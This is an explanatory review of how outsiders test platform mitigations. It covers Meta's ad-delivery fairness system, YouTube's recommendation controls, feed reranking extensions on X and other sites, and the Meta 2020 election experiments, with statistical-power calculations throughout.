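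Every four months, Meta sent Guidehouse a table with one row per housing ad, giving the impressions by group and the variance Meta had calculated. Guidehouse redid the arithmetic, and its coverage figures matched Meta's exactly in *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), published in June. They matched again in its October report that year. These matches rule out a mistake in the last steps of the calculation, but not an error in the impression counts, because both companies started with the same counts.

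Guidehouse had no data on individual users, so it tested the earlier steps with invented people. It generated 10 million combinations of surname and postcode, assigned them to 10,000 imaginary ads, and had Meta run them through its process for sampling users. It also compared Meta's race estimates with its own. Questions about the results led Meta to discover a fault that had left some of its samples too small, which it corrected in January 2024. Guidehouse also found that Meta had left out some ads that advertisers had labelled as both housing and something else. After Guidehouse allowed for the largest possible effect of all the problems in the January–April data, Meta still passed, though in one case it scored only 81.9% against a required 81.0%.

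The settlement lets the reviewer ask for any further information it considers necessary, but only to verify the coverage targets. If Meta refuses, the dispute can go to court. Guidehouse received no data on what the ads cost, and it did not run ads of its own.

The targets also lack a control condition. They set a level that coverage must reach with the system running, so meeting them doesn't show how much of that coverage is due to the system. If 75% of housing ads would have been within 10% on race without the system, it has achieved much less than if 40% would have been.

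### Switching the system on with a label

Meta applies the system to any ad that the advertiser labels as a housing ad, so Imana and colleagues supplied the missing control by running each ad with the label and again without it. They used ads for things other than housing, because Meta requires the label on real housing ads and may reject those that lack it. Meta doesn't seem to reject other ads that carry the label.

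The auditors used six ads: one for a hair product, one for golf, two for universities, one for insurance and one for financial services. They chose ads that Meta was likely to deliver unevenly, so that the system would have something to correct. They ran each ad in matched pairs on three audiences to measure race and three to measure gender, for a total of 36 pairs. Each copy had a budget of $20, ran for 24 hours and received about 1,500 impressions on average.

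Meta tells advertisers the gender of the people who saw an ad, and roughly where they live, but not their race. The researchers worked around this with North Carolina's public voter records, which list each voter's race. They uploaded lists of 30,000 voters, evenly divided between Black and White and between men and women. They took the Black voters from one group of the state's television markets and the White voters from the others, so they could infer a viewer's race from the market where Meta reported the impression.

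The system had a large effect on variance by race, which was above 10% without the housing label and below 10% with it in all 18 pairs. With the label, it was below 5% in 15 pairs. Variance by gender needed less correction because it was already below 5% without the system in 15 of the 18 pairs.

The system also made the ads less effective. On average, the copies with the system on reached 9.82% fewer people and cost 12.02% more per person reached. These figures shouldn't count as two independent pieces of evidence, because they measure nearly the same thing. If both copies spend their full $20, reaching 9.82% fewer people raises the cost per person by 1 ÷ 0.9018 − 1 = 10.9%, and averaging over pairs of different sizes can account for the rest.

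The researchers then ran the hair-product ad with the labels for employment and credit, to which Meta had extended the system voluntarily.

| Label on the hair-product ad | Share of impressions shown to Black users | Distance from the estimated baseline (42%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60–65% | 18–23 points |
| Housing | 43–44% | 1–2 points |
| Employment or credit | 55–60% | 13–18 points |

The voluntary version made little difference. The same hair-product ad came within the 10% limit all three times it ran as a housing ad, but never with either of the other labels. One ad can't show how Meta treats job ads in general, and the housing targets allow some ads to exceed 10%. Meta hasn't committed to any coverage target for employment or credit, so it could run a weaker version for those ads without breaking a promise.

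### Whether the pairs isolate the system

In a perfect matched pair, the two copies would compete for the same people at the same time. Earlier audits came close. *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2024) paired ads for for-profit colleges, which have historically enrolled more Black students, with ads for public universities. It aimed both at the same audience at once, so that anything affecting that audience, such as more White users being online that day, would affect both ads. Meta showed the for-profit colleges' ads to relatively more Black users, and the difference was statistically significant for two of the three pairs of schools. The Variance Reduction System did not cover education ads.

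That arrangement doesn't work for two copies of one ad, because they would bid against each other. The researchers therefore gave the copies with and without the system separate audiences, which may have attracted different competition from other advertisers. Both audiences were random samples from the same voter records, so any difference in competition should add noise to the comparison without favouring either copy. Noise can't plausibly explain a drop in variance by race in all 18 pairs. The changes in reach and cost were smaller and went the other way in some pairs, so the exact percentages are less certain than the direction of the changes.

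The baseline is a more serious problem, because outsiders can't see how many ads each person saw in the past month and so can't calculate the eligible ratio. Imana and colleagues estimated it by averaging the delivery ratios of all the ads that had the system on, which came to 42% Black and 58% White, and 45% male and 55% female. They then measured how far each ad was from that average. This partly assumes what the test is meant to show. If the system had pushed every ad to the same wrong ratio, the ads would all have been close to their average and would have appeared to have a low variance.

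The researchers could partly check the estimated baseline, because Meta reports roughly how many voters on an uploaded list it has matched to accounts. For these lists, the matched accounts were about 43% Black and 45% male, very close to the baseline. The researchers got these figures without using the treated ads' results. But the real eligible ratio also depends on how many ads each group saw. If Black users had seen 20% more ads per person than White users, the ratio would be (0.43 × 1.2) ÷ (0.43 × 1.2 + 0.57) = 47.5%. The hair-product ad would still have been within 10 points of that ratio with the housing label and more than 10 points away without it, so the baseline would have to be very wrong to overturn the result. The ad's drop from 60–65% to 43–44% is a direct comparison of delivery and doesn't depend on the baseline.

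A housing label might also do more than switch the system on. According to Meta's developer documentation, the housing and employment labels both restrict audiences. The researchers used identical audiences for both copies, but Meta could treat labelled ads differently in ways it doesn't disclose. The employment label, which the researchers tested for another purpose, carries similar restrictions but left most of the racial skew in place, so such restrictions are unlikely to have evened out the housing copies. It is less clear whether some other effect of the housing label contributed to the higher cost.

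Race and region also coincide in this design, so the results would have looked the same if the system had for some reason evened out delivery between television markets instead of between races. Earlier audits dealt with this by repeating every test with the markets swapped. The researchers left out the repeat because it would have doubled their costs and had made little difference before.

The size of the effects may not carry over to ordinary housing ads. The researchers picked strongly skewed ads, and the system has to change more bids to correct these than to correct weakly skewed ones. A housing ad that already reaches a balanced audience might cost hardly any more. Their ads were also small and ran for only a day, and the system took a few hours to begin working.

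### What the target leaves out

A company can meet the settlement's targets without showing housing ads to more people in the groups that were missing out. Imana and colleagues identify three reasons for this.

The first is that variance counts impressions rather than people. In their example, an ad for a flat appears once to each of 100 men and 100 times to a single woman. Men and women each received half of the impressions, so if the eligible ratio is also half and half, the variance is zero, even though 100 men and only one woman saw the ad. Measuring variance in *reach*, the number of different people who see an ad, would capture this difference.

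Coverage counts every ad equally, whether it was seen a thousand times or a million. Meta must keep 81% of ads with more than 1,000 impressions within 10% on race, and may choose which 19% to leave out. To estimate how much this could matter, the researchers took about 33,000 political ads, for which Meta publishes figures, and assumed that impressions vary to a similar degree among housing ads. Leaving out the 19% of ads with the most impressions would exempt 78.9% of all impressions, compared with about 19% if the ads were chosen at random. At the stricter 5% threshold, Meta can leave out 39% of ads, and the 39% with the most impressions account for 90.3% of the total.

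This calculation shows what the settlement permits, and the researchers have no evidence that Meta spared its large advertisers. The compliance figures are weak evidence that it didn't. In May–August 2024, Guidehouse found that 85.5% of ads with more than 1,000 impressions were within 10% on race, compared with 83.8% of all ads with at least 300. However, the delivery of small ads varies more by chance, and an ad with 2,000 impressions is still tiny. Guidehouse could settle the question, because Meta's tables give the number of impressions for every ad. The researchers recommend that it do so, and that future settlements set separate coverage targets for small and large advertisers.

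The remaining gap is levelling down. Because variance depends on the groups' shares, a platform can reduce it by showing an ad less often to the group that sees it most. Suppose an ad gets 600 impressions among men and 400 among women, and the eligible ratio is half men and half women. Cutting the men's impressions to 400 reduces the variance from 0.1 to zero without showing the ad to any more women.

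Something like this happened in the experiments. The researchers looked closely at the six pairs for the hair-product ad, which Meta tends to show to Black women. As intended, the system reduced the number of Black users and the number of women who saw it. But in four of the six pairs, the ad also reached fewer people in the other group. In a fifth, one group lost a good deal and the other did not gain correspondingly. (The researchers later corrected an error in their figures for men, which did not change these conclusions.)

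The result matters because the settlement's measure can't detect it. Guidehouse and the researchers both correctly found that variance met the required standard, but only the researchers looked at how many people the ads reached. The result comes from only six pairs for one product, and nobody is harmed by missing a hair-product ad.

Ebadolahi adds that the system covers only race and gender, each on its own, and ignores characteristics such as disability and national origin. Treating race and gender separately can hide disparities between groups defined by both. If half of an ad's impressions went to Black men and half to White women, the ad would be balanced by race and by gender, but no Black woman would see it.

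### Splitting the budget instead

Meta could argue that fairer ad delivery necessarily costs more. An ad costs least per viewer when the platform can show it to whoever is cheapest to reach, so any rule that restricts this choice should raise the price. Imana and colleagues tested whether the increase had to be this large.

They split each $20 budget into four $5 campaigns, aimed separately at Black women, Black men, White women and White men. They compared the combined results with those of a single $20 campaign that had the system on, again in 36 pairs with the same six ads. In the vast majority of pairs, the split campaigns reached more people in every group, at a lower cost per person.

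This is good evidence that the system wastes money, because a very crude alternative did better on the same budget. It is weaker evidence that splitting the budget is the right replacement. Equal spending doesn't guarantee equal impressions, since some groups cost more to reach, and the number of campaigns grows quickly as more characteristics are added. Housing advertisers can't split the budget with Meta's standard tools, because the settlement bars targeting options that describe protected groups. Meta would have to do it for them, using the same estimates of race it already uses. The researchers present the method as proof that better options exist and do not recommend it as a finished solution.

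They also suggest less drastic changes. Meta could require that the system never reduce an ad's total impressions, which would rule out the simplest form of levelling down. It could also bear some of the cost by changing how it prices these ads. Advertisers currently bear the cost without knowing it, because Meta doesn't report how the system changed their bids.

### After the settlement

The settlement had a four-year term. When the two sides agreed on the coverage targets in January 2023, the U.S. Department of Justice announced that Meta would be subject to court oversight and regular review until 27 June 2026. The department last updated its case page, *United States v. Meta Platforms*, in January 2025, and the latest review listed there covers May to August 2024.

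The settlement has expired, so it no longer requires Meta to run the system for housing ads or to report how well it works. Meta may well have kept the system, since it had already chosen to extend it to other ads. But Meta's record with employment and credit ads is a reason not to assume that a voluntary version works as well as a required one.

An outsider could find out by repeating the experiment. It needs no special access, the researchers have published their data, and the advertising for all 36 pairs cost at most 36 × 2 × $20 = $1,440. This is an advantage over Guidehouse's method, which works only as long as Meta keeps sending tables. But the experiment depends on the fact that an ad's label happens to determine whether Meta applies the system to it. If Meta began rejecting ads with the wrong label, or applied the system to every ad, outsiders would lose their control condition.

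### Safety tools on YouTube and Instagram

Other platforms offer mitigations that are easier for outsiders to test because users can switch them on themselves. YouTube, for example, has several buttons for rejecting unwanted videos. In *Does This Button Work?* (2022), Ricks and McCrosky of the Mozilla Foundation, an internet advocacy non-profit, tested four of these buttons with nearly 23,000 volunteers who had installed a browser extension. The extension added a single button for stopping recommendations like the current video. Pressing it sent YouTube one of the four kinds of feedback, depending on the volunteer's group, or nothing if the volunteer was in the control group.

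The researchers then counted how often YouTube recommended videos similar to the ones a volunteer had rejected. Compared with the control group, "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of these unwanted recommendations and removing a video from the watch history prevented 29%. The dislike button prevented 12% and "Not interested" 11%.

The control group makes this a strong test, because people who reject a video may see fewer like it anyway as their interests change. YouTube objected to the harm measure, saying its controls deliberately don't block whole topics because that could create an echo chamber for viewers. The objection is somewhat persuasive for "Don't recommend channel", which is only meant to remove one channel, but much less so for "Not interested", which a viewer could reasonably expect to do more than it did. The figures describe YouTube in 2022 and may not hold for its current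 recommendations.

*Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* reports a 2025 test of whether the protections Meta advertised for teenagers on Instagram worked. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director, ran the test with academic researchers and child-safety groups. They set up test accounts and tried 47 safety tools. They judged that 30 were ineffective or no longer available, nine worked with limitations, and eight worked as described.

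Meta replied that the report misrepresented its tools, and that teenagers with the protections saw less sensitive content, had less unwanted contact and spent less time on Instagram at night. As in the dispute over ChatGPT's teen settings, the two sides were measuring different things. A control condition would have added little for many of the tools. If Meta says an adult stranger can't message a teenager, and a test message arrives, the tool has failed in that case. But a count of failed tools gives equal weight to minor and important ones, and it can't show how much harm the protections prevent overall. Meta's claim is about this overall effect, and checking it would require comparing similar teenagers with and without the protections, using data that only Meta holds.

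In August 2026, Meta settled with 29 states that had accused it of harming children and addicting them to its platforms. Meta will pay up to $17.1 billion and must make major changes to Facebook and Instagram (Deese, 2026, *Meta agrees to settle claims with 29 states over addictive platforms*).

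## Changing what users see through a browser extension

The tests of Meta's housing label and YouTube's buttons relied on controls that the companies had already built. Outsiders can also test a mitigation that no platform offers by using a browser extension to alter pages on a volunteer's screen, then asking the volunteer what difference it made.

Lam, Pandit and colleagues (2023) argue in *Sociotechnical Audits* that auditors should study an algorithm and its users together, because each changes in response to the other. They applied this idea to targeted advertising, which rests on the belief that people respond better to ads chosen for them. For a week, their Chrome extension recorded the ads shown to each participant. The researchers then paired participants at random, and for a second week the extension replaced each person's ads with ads targeted at their partner.

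Of the 402 people who joined, 244 finished. After each week, they rated a collage of ads they had just seen on a seven-point scale. Average interest fell from 3.89 to 2.74 after the swap, and the feeling that the ads represented them fell from 4.10 to 2.77. No group kept its own ads for both weeks, so some of the drop could have happened without the swap. But in the first survey, before the swap, participants also rated individual ads, and they already preferred the ones aimed at them to the ones that weren't. A change in ratings over time can't explain that preference, because they rated both kinds of ad in the same survey.

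After a week of seeing their partner's ads, participants' interest in those ads rose by 16.9% on average, while interest in their own fell by 1.6%. Lam and colleagues suggest that much of targeting's success may come from familiarity with the ads, which would weaken the case for collecting so much personal data. The evidence for this is weaker, because a statistical model covering both kinds of ad found no significant change in interest between the two weeks, and the study had no comparison group that rated a stranger's ads twice without seeing them in between.

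### From the platform's server to the screen

In *Reranking Social Media Feeds*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) explain how to build such an extension, drawing on an experiment they ran on X. When someone opens X in a browser, the page requests posts from X's server and receives a batch of about 35. The extension replaces the browser function that handles these requests with its own version, so it can hold the posts before the page displays them. It sends the text of the posts to the researchers' server, where a program scores each post, reorders the batch and sends it back. The extension then passes the reordered batch to the page, which displays it as usual. The like and reply buttons still work because the posts are genuine.

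All this has to happen quickly. In the X experiment, a small classifier took about half a second to pick out the political posts. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo then answered eight yes-or-no questions about each one, handling up to ten posts at a time, and the program treated any answer that took more than eight seconds as a no. Participants waited about three seconds when they first opened the feed, and new batches then loaded in the background as they scrolled. The control group's posts went through the same process but came back in their original order, so both groups had the same wait.

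An extension can fairly easily move a post down or delete it. Promoting a certain kind of post is harder, because the extension receives only the posts the platform has already picked for that person. To add others, researchers can write new posts, collect them from a list of public accounts, or take them from other participants' feeds, with care not to expose private ones. An extension can also rewrite a post or change the number of likes it displays.

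Researchers need the user's consent for any of these changes. Piccardi and colleagues recommend telling participants beforehand what data the extension collects and letting them withdraw at any time. They also recommend explaining any deception after the experiment, because describing the change in full beforehand would influence participants' answers.

### Turning partisan hostility down and up on X

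The experiment tested whether hostile political posts make people dislike supporters of the other party, a feeling that political scientists call *affective polarization*. For *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) recruited Democrats and Republicans in July and August 2024, during the US election campaign. The eight questions about each post covered attitudes such as dislike of opponents, support for political violence and opposition to working with the other party. The researchers classed a post as hostile if it expressed at least four of the eight attitudes.

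The 1,256 people who completed the study each took part in one of two parallel experiments, each with its own randomly assigned control group. The extension left everyone's feed unchanged for the first three days. For the next seven, it showed the treated group fewer hostile posts in one experiment and more in the other.

To reduce exposure, the extension moved each hostile post down by its position × its score × 10 places. A post in third place that expressed five of the attitudes would drop 3 × 5 × 10 = 150 places. Participants saw an average of 158 posts a day, so they would rarely reach it. To increase exposure, the extension inserted hostile posts that X had recommended to other participants from the same party in the previous 24 hours.

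| Difference from the control group | Less hostile content (727 people) | More hostile content (529 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile posts seen | −91.2% | +23.1% |
| Warmth toward the other party, surveyed after the experiment | +2.11 (0.15 to 4.06) | −2.48 (−4.79 to −0.17) |
| Warmth toward the other party, surveyed within the feed | +3.24 (1.21 to 5.27) | −2.56 (−4.53 to −0.59) |
| Anger, surveyed within the feed | −5.05 (−7.68 to −2.42) | +5.13 (2.05 to 8.22) |
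| Sadness, surveyed within the feed | −3.68 (−6.42 to −0.94) | +4.38 (1.00 to 7.76) |

The last four rows use scales from 0 to 100, and the brackets give 95% confidence intervals. The intervals for the main result are wide, so reducing hostile content might have raised warmth by four points or by almost nothing. The two experiments are more convincing together than either would be alone, because changing the feed in opposite directions moved feelings in opposite directions. The effects on anger and sadness did not show up in the survey after the experiment, so they were probably brief.

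Surprisingly, cutting hostile posts by 91% and increasing them by 23% had effects of about the same size. Hostile posts made up about 10.6% of the feed, or roughly 17 a day for someone who saw 158, so the cut removed about 15 a day and the increase added only about four. The effects were similar possibly because the extension chose the added posts from the 100 with the highest scores, so they were probably more hostile than the ones it moved down. The estimates are also imprecise, so the true effects may differ from each other a good deal.

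It seems unlikely that participants guessed the purpose of the study and gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted. 74.2% said the extension had not affected their experience of X, and a program could not distinguish treated participants from controls based on their comments.

Piccardi and colleagues found no significant effect on likes, shares, replies, new posts or time spent, and suggest that a platform could adopt the change without losing much engagement, but the study was too small to establish that. People who saw less hostile content spent 42.2 minutes a day on X, compared with 46.8 for their controls, and a platform would care about a 10% loss if it were real. The difference may well be due to chance, since people who saw more hostile content also spent less time on X than their controls did.

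### Five ranking methods on three platforms

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger and longer test. The researchers held a competition for ranking methods that might improve how people relate to one another, chose three winners and added two methods of their own. From September 2024 to February 2025, their extension applied the five methods to Facebook, X and Reddit. They randomly assigned two-sevenths of the participants to a control group and one-seventh to each method. Every participant's feed stayed unchanged for at least the first two weeks, and the researchers' server took the same half-second to respond to everyone, including the controls.

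| Method | What it did to the feed | Effect on polarization | Effect on reported experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments with qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | −0.015 | −0.025 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, threats and outrage | −0.042* | −0.016 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that contradict party stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* |
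| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both parties to value | −0.011 | −0.010 |
| Add News | Added posts from 95 news outlets, up to 15% of the feed | −0.044* | −0.068* |
| All five together | | −0.027* | −0.038* |

The effects are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary, and an asterisk marks those statistically significant at the 5% level. A negative number is better for polarization but worse for experience.

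The paper gives its sample as 9,386 people, but the group sizes in its main table add up to 9,709. That table counts everyone whose extension supplied data, and 323 of them never completed the first survey. The sample of 9,386 leaves them out. (A recruitment table gives the larger figure as 9,701, and the paper does not explain the difference of eight.)

The polarization index combines two gaps: how much more warmly people feel toward their own party's voters than toward the other's, and how much more comfortable they are having friends from their own party. The warmth gap narrowed by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, although this result alone is significant only at the 10% level. About half of the fall in the index came from people feeling cooler toward their own side, so someone who wants partisans to think better of their opponents would count only the other half. By that standard, comparing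 the 1.5 points with the 2.11 points on X also overstates the result, because the X figure is the change in warmth toward the other party alone.

The evidence that the methods made social media less pleasant is stronger than the evidence that they reduced polarization. Stray and colleagues asked participants whether they had made meaningful connections, learned something useful, or seen something that affected them badly or that they considered bad for the world. The combined answers got worse, mainly under Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. The researchers suggest that negative news and challenges to people's beliefs may be unpleasant, and that these methods may have displaced posts from accounts people had chosen to follow.

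The researchers had named ten main outcomes in advance, and testing that many makes a false positive more likely. A strict correction would require a p-value below 0.005 for each result instead of 0.05. The worsening in experience meets that threshold, but the fall in polarization, at about 0.02, does not. Polarization fell under all five methods, which strengthens the evidence somewhat. But all five were compared with the same control group, so an unusual control group would have shifted all five results in the same direction.

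Several other outcomes did not change significantly: well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy with the other party, support for political violence, and beliefs about how much the other side supports it. Even Add News did not make people better at telling true headlines from false ones. General trust in other people, a secondary outcome, reportedly rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale. The questionnaire put distrust at the top of that scale, so this finding is correct only if the researchers reversed the scores, which the paper doesn't mention.

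### Time spent on each platform

Participants with a changed feed spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 fewer on Reddit than the controls, but 0.32 more on X. Stray and colleagues call the effects on engagement small and sometimes positive, and conclude that economic trade-offs do not rule out healthier algorithms. Average daily use in these browsers was only about 5.6 minutes for Facebook, 1.8 for Reddit and 3.0 for X, so the changes amount to roughly 7%, 11% and 11%.

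The paper presents these figures as averages over all five methods, but they seem to describe only the two that promote bridging posts. They match the paper's separate results for those two methods to within 0.001 minutes on every platform. This is probably because the statistical model compares people only with others who joined on the same date and are at the same stage of the experiment on the same day. The other three methods started about a month later than the date the researchers assigned to most of the controls, so the model had no controls to compare with nearly all of the people using those methods.

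The paper also compares each method with the control group in a way that avoids this problem. The simple average of those five results is −0.29 minutes a day for Facebook, −0.12 for Reddit and +0.13 for X. The gain on X is less than half the headline figure, and it averages opposite effects. "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" added almost half a minute a day, while "Diverse Approval" took away about the same amount. A platform considering one of these methods would learn more from that method's result than from the average.

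### How many people a test needs

Effects this small are hard to tell from chance. A study's *statistical power* is the probability that it will produce a significant result if the real effect has a given size. Researchers commonly aim for 80%. For a simple comparison of two equal groups, surveyed once, the number of people required is:

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ effect²

The effect is in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for significance: an estimate has to be at least 1.96 times its standard error, which measures how much it would vary by chance between repeats of the study. The 0.84 is the extra margin needed for 80% of repeats to pass that threshold. For the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's effect on polarization, the calculation gives:

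2 × 7.84 ÷ 0.027² = 15.68 ÷ 0.000729 ≈ 21,500 people per group

Because the formula squares the effect, detecting one half as large takes four times as many people.

Surveying people before the experiment as well as after it can reduce the number of people required. Most of the variation in people's answers comes from lasting differences between them, since a committed partisan in September is usually still one in January. These differences cancel out if researchers compare how much each person changed. The variance of a change is 2 × (1 − r) times the variance of a single answer, where r is the correlation between a person's first and second answers, and the required number of people is multiplied by the same factor. Researchers can instead keep the second answer as the outcome and adjust it statistically for the first, which gives a factor of 1 − r².

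| Correlation between first and second answers | People per group, comparing changes | People per group, adjusting for the first answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 21,500 | 16,100 |
| 0.75 | 10,800 | 9,400 |
| 0.9 | 4,300 | 4,100 |

Stray and colleagues compared changes in people's survey answers, while Piccardi and colleagues adjusted for the first answer. Adjusting never needs more people than comparing changes, and it is clearly better when answers are unstable. When the correlation between the first and second answers is 0.5, comparing changes gains nothing, because using both answers adds as much noise as it removes.

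The Challenge's results show how much this helped in practice. About 53% of its participants answered a later survey, or roughly 1,400 controls and 3,600 others. The gap in warmth between the parties had a standard deviation of 35.07 points, so a single survey of these people would have given a standard error of:

35.07 × √(1 ÷ 1,400 + 1 ÷ 3,600) ≈ 1.10 points

The published standard error is 0.79. Since (0.79 ÷ 1.10)² is about 0.5, the first survey improved precision roughly as much as doubling the number of participants would have, although some of the gain came from participants who answered two later surveys instead of one.

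The 0.027 figure may be too low. In standard deviations, the gap in warmth narrowed by 1.48 ÷ 35.07 = 0.042 and the gap in comfort with friends by 0.065 ÷ 1.89 = 0.034. The average of two standardised measures has a standard deviation of at most 1, so an index of these two should show an effect of at least 0.038. The researchers probably averaged the parts without rescaling the result. With an effect of 0.038, a simple comparison would need about 11,000 people per group instead of 21,500.

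Even with these savings, the Challenge was somewhat too small. The standard error of its main result was 0.012, so it had 80% power only for effects of at least 2.8 × 0.012 = 0.034 on the same index. If the true effect is 0.027, its power was about 60%, and its power to detect the effect of a single method was about one in three. With power that low, it is unsurprising that two methods reached significance and three did not, and this is poor evidence that those two work better.

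The X experiment also had less power than its researchers planned. They used a 70-person pilot to choose a sample size that should have given them a 95% chance of detecting a two-point change. Their confidence interval implies a standard error of about one point, which puts that chance at only about 50%. When power is that low, estimates that reach significance tend to be too large, because smaller ones fail the test. The true effect of reducing hostile content may well be below the estimated 2.11 points.

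### What an extension can't reach

People do much of their browsing on phones, where these extensions don't run. Altering a platform's official app may break its terms of service and expose researchers to legal risk. The Challenge accepted only people who did at least 30% of their social media browsing on a computer. Even so, its extension recorded an average of only about 8.5 minutes of use a day across all three platforms, while more than half of the participants said they spent over 90 minutes a day on social media. Most of them therefore saw the altered feeds for a small part of their time on social media. A platform that changed its own ranking would also reach people on their phones, and the effect might be larger, though nobody can calculate how much larger from these results.

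Recruitment and drop-out also limit what such studies can show. Stray and colleagues screened about 255,000 people and spent over $400,000 on recruitment. About 17,000 people installed the extension, but many removed it within a week, and only 3,739 answered the last survey. These early removals can't have biased the comparison between groups, because nobody's feed had changed yet. Later, treated participants and controls answered the surveys at almost the same rate. The results may still not apply to the far larger number of people who wouldn't install unfamiliar software for a few dollars.

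Researchers also lack the platform's full stock of posts, so they have to find their own and keep collecting new ones. The Challenge's scraper for Facebook news stopped working around the last week of October. Another fault affected Challenging Stereotypes from about 12 to 28 January, so its users got political posts more than three days old during most of the final survey. A platform running the same method would have fresher posts and far more to choose from. A weak result for a method that adds content may therefore reflect a poor supply of posts rather than a flaw in the method.

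The platform's own algorithm keeps running while the extension is in use. If someone stops liking hostile posts because the extension has moved them out of sight, X may start recommending fewer of them. In their guide, Piccardi and colleagues warn that this makes it harder to tell what caused a result, because the measured effect then includes the platform's reaction as well as the researchers' change.

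An extension changes what its users read but not what everyone else writes. If a platform rewarded constructive posts for all its users, politicians and journalists might write more of them to gain attention. Stray and colleagues expect this to increase the benefits, which is plausible, but authors might also learn to imitate whatever the classifier counts as compassion or reasoning while staying just as hostile. A study of a few thousand scattered users can't show which would happen, because those users are too small a part of any author's audience to affect how the author writes.

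### How much a point and a half matters

The gap in how warmly American partisans feel toward the two parties has grown by about 0.6 points a year over four decades, so Stray and colleagues equate their 1.5-point reduction with reversing two and a half years of growth. Piccardi and colleagues equate theirs with three years. These comparisons make the effects sound large, but the ranking methods in the Challenge closed less than 4% of the average gap, which was about 40 points.

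Other attempts to reduce polarization, such as having people read a corrective message, have larger effects at first. A review cited by Stray and colleagues found an average change of 5.4 points, but most of the attempts were single sessions, and the review expressed doubt that their effects would last or that anyone could deliver them to millions of people. A ranking change can run indefinitely for every user, which is the best argument for taking a small effect seriously. However, experiments with Meta around the 2020 US election and a later experiment on X's feed found no effect on polarization, although they tested different changes.

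The value of even a lasting reduction in dislike of the other party depends on its effects. Some political scientists think that such dislike weakens support for democratic rules and can lead to violence, while others have found little evidence of this. The Challenge measured support for political violence directly. The estimated effect of the ranking methods was an increase of 0.020 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.015 to 0.055. Any reduction among these participants was therefore probably smaller than 0.015 standard deviations.

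## Switching a platform's algorithm on and off

Browser extensions can change only part of what people see, but a platform can change its ranking on every device and for as many users as it likes. Meta did this with outside academics during the 2020 US election, in what Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) calls the first partnership of its kind by any technology company. Three years later, another team tested X's algorithm without X's help, using a setting open to every user. Its results suggest that people have overinterpreted Meta's results.

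### How the partnership worked

Talia Jomini Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University led the academic side of the project and chose 15 other researchers. According to the University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*, the academics picked the questions and designs, and Meta could reject a design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons. Meta could not censor the findings, and the lead academics had the final say over the papers. Meta funded the project, but the academics took no money from the company.

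Michael Wagner, a journalism professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, observed the project for three years and sat in on about 350 online meetings. He told Hendrix (2023), in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, that the work was trustworthy but had "independence by permission". The academics could check Meta's code and watch its staff run analyses, but never held the raw data on individual users. Former employees told Wagner that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything. For instance, Meta told one team that they couldn't have data on who follows whom. After a journal had accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher remarked that the team could have used such data after all. Wagner couldn't tell whether this was evasion or a misunderstanding.

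Meta also refused to let the academics design new changes to the feed. They could turn existing features off or down, but they couldn't test ranking methods like those in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge.

### Three changes to the feed

Meta recruited participants through invitations at the top of their feeds. According to Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, about 14.6 million Facebook users saw an invitation and 193,880 (1.3%) agreed to take part. Three experiments then ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020, each with a randomly assigned control group that kept the normal feed.

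*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes the first experiment, which replaced the ranked feed with one that showed the newest posts first. About 23,000 Facebook users took part, along with a separate group on Instagram. The same lead researchers ran the second experiment, which removed all reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) describes the third, which studied 23,377 Facebook users. For the treated group, the researchers moved down all posts from friends, pages and groups that shared the user's politics, including nonpolitical posts.

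| Change on Facebook, compared with the control group | Newest posts first | No reshared posts | Fewer like-minded sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political content, as a share of the feed | +15% | nearly −20% | slightly lower |
| Content from untrustworthy sources, as a share of the feed | +69% | −31% | −28% |
| Time spent on Facebook | −21% | −5% | no significant change |

The control group spent 73% more time on Facebook than the average US user and the chronological group spent 37% more, so the chronological feed cut time on Facebook by 1 − (1.37 ÷ 1.73) = 21%. Some of that time probably went to competitors, since Iyer reports that people with the chronological feed spent more time on TikTok and YouTube.

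In the third experiment, posts from like-minded sources fell from 53.7% to 36.2% of what people saw. More of the replacement posts came from politically neutral sources than from the other side, and people became more likely to react to the like-minded posts they still saw.

None of the three changes had a significant effect on affective polarization or people's positions on political issues. Removing reshared posts did make people know less about the news, because reshares also include a lot of reliable reporting.

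### What the null results rule out

Guess and colleagues concluded that their findings "rule out even modest effects", in a passage quoted in Reason's *Our News Feeds Ourselves* (2023). Whether that is right depends on what counts as modest. The economist Cunningham (2023) points out that the 95% confidence intervals for affective polarization extended about 0.03 standard deviations either side of the estimates. That implies a standard error of about 0.015, so the experiments had 80% power only for effects of at least 2.8 × 0.015 = 0.042. (Nyhan and colleagues give a detectable effect of 0.019 for their sample. Their main results also weight participants to resemble Facebook's users in general, which usually makes estimates less precise.)

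The Prosocial Ranking Challenge found an effect of 0.027. A Meta experiment would have had only about a 40% chance of detecting an effect that size. If the true effect is nearer to 0.038, as the Challenge's survey answers imply, the chance would have been about 70%. Dean Eckles had expected effects of 0.02 or less and therefore "severe power problems", as he wrote in *New research on social media during the 2020 election, and my predictions*.

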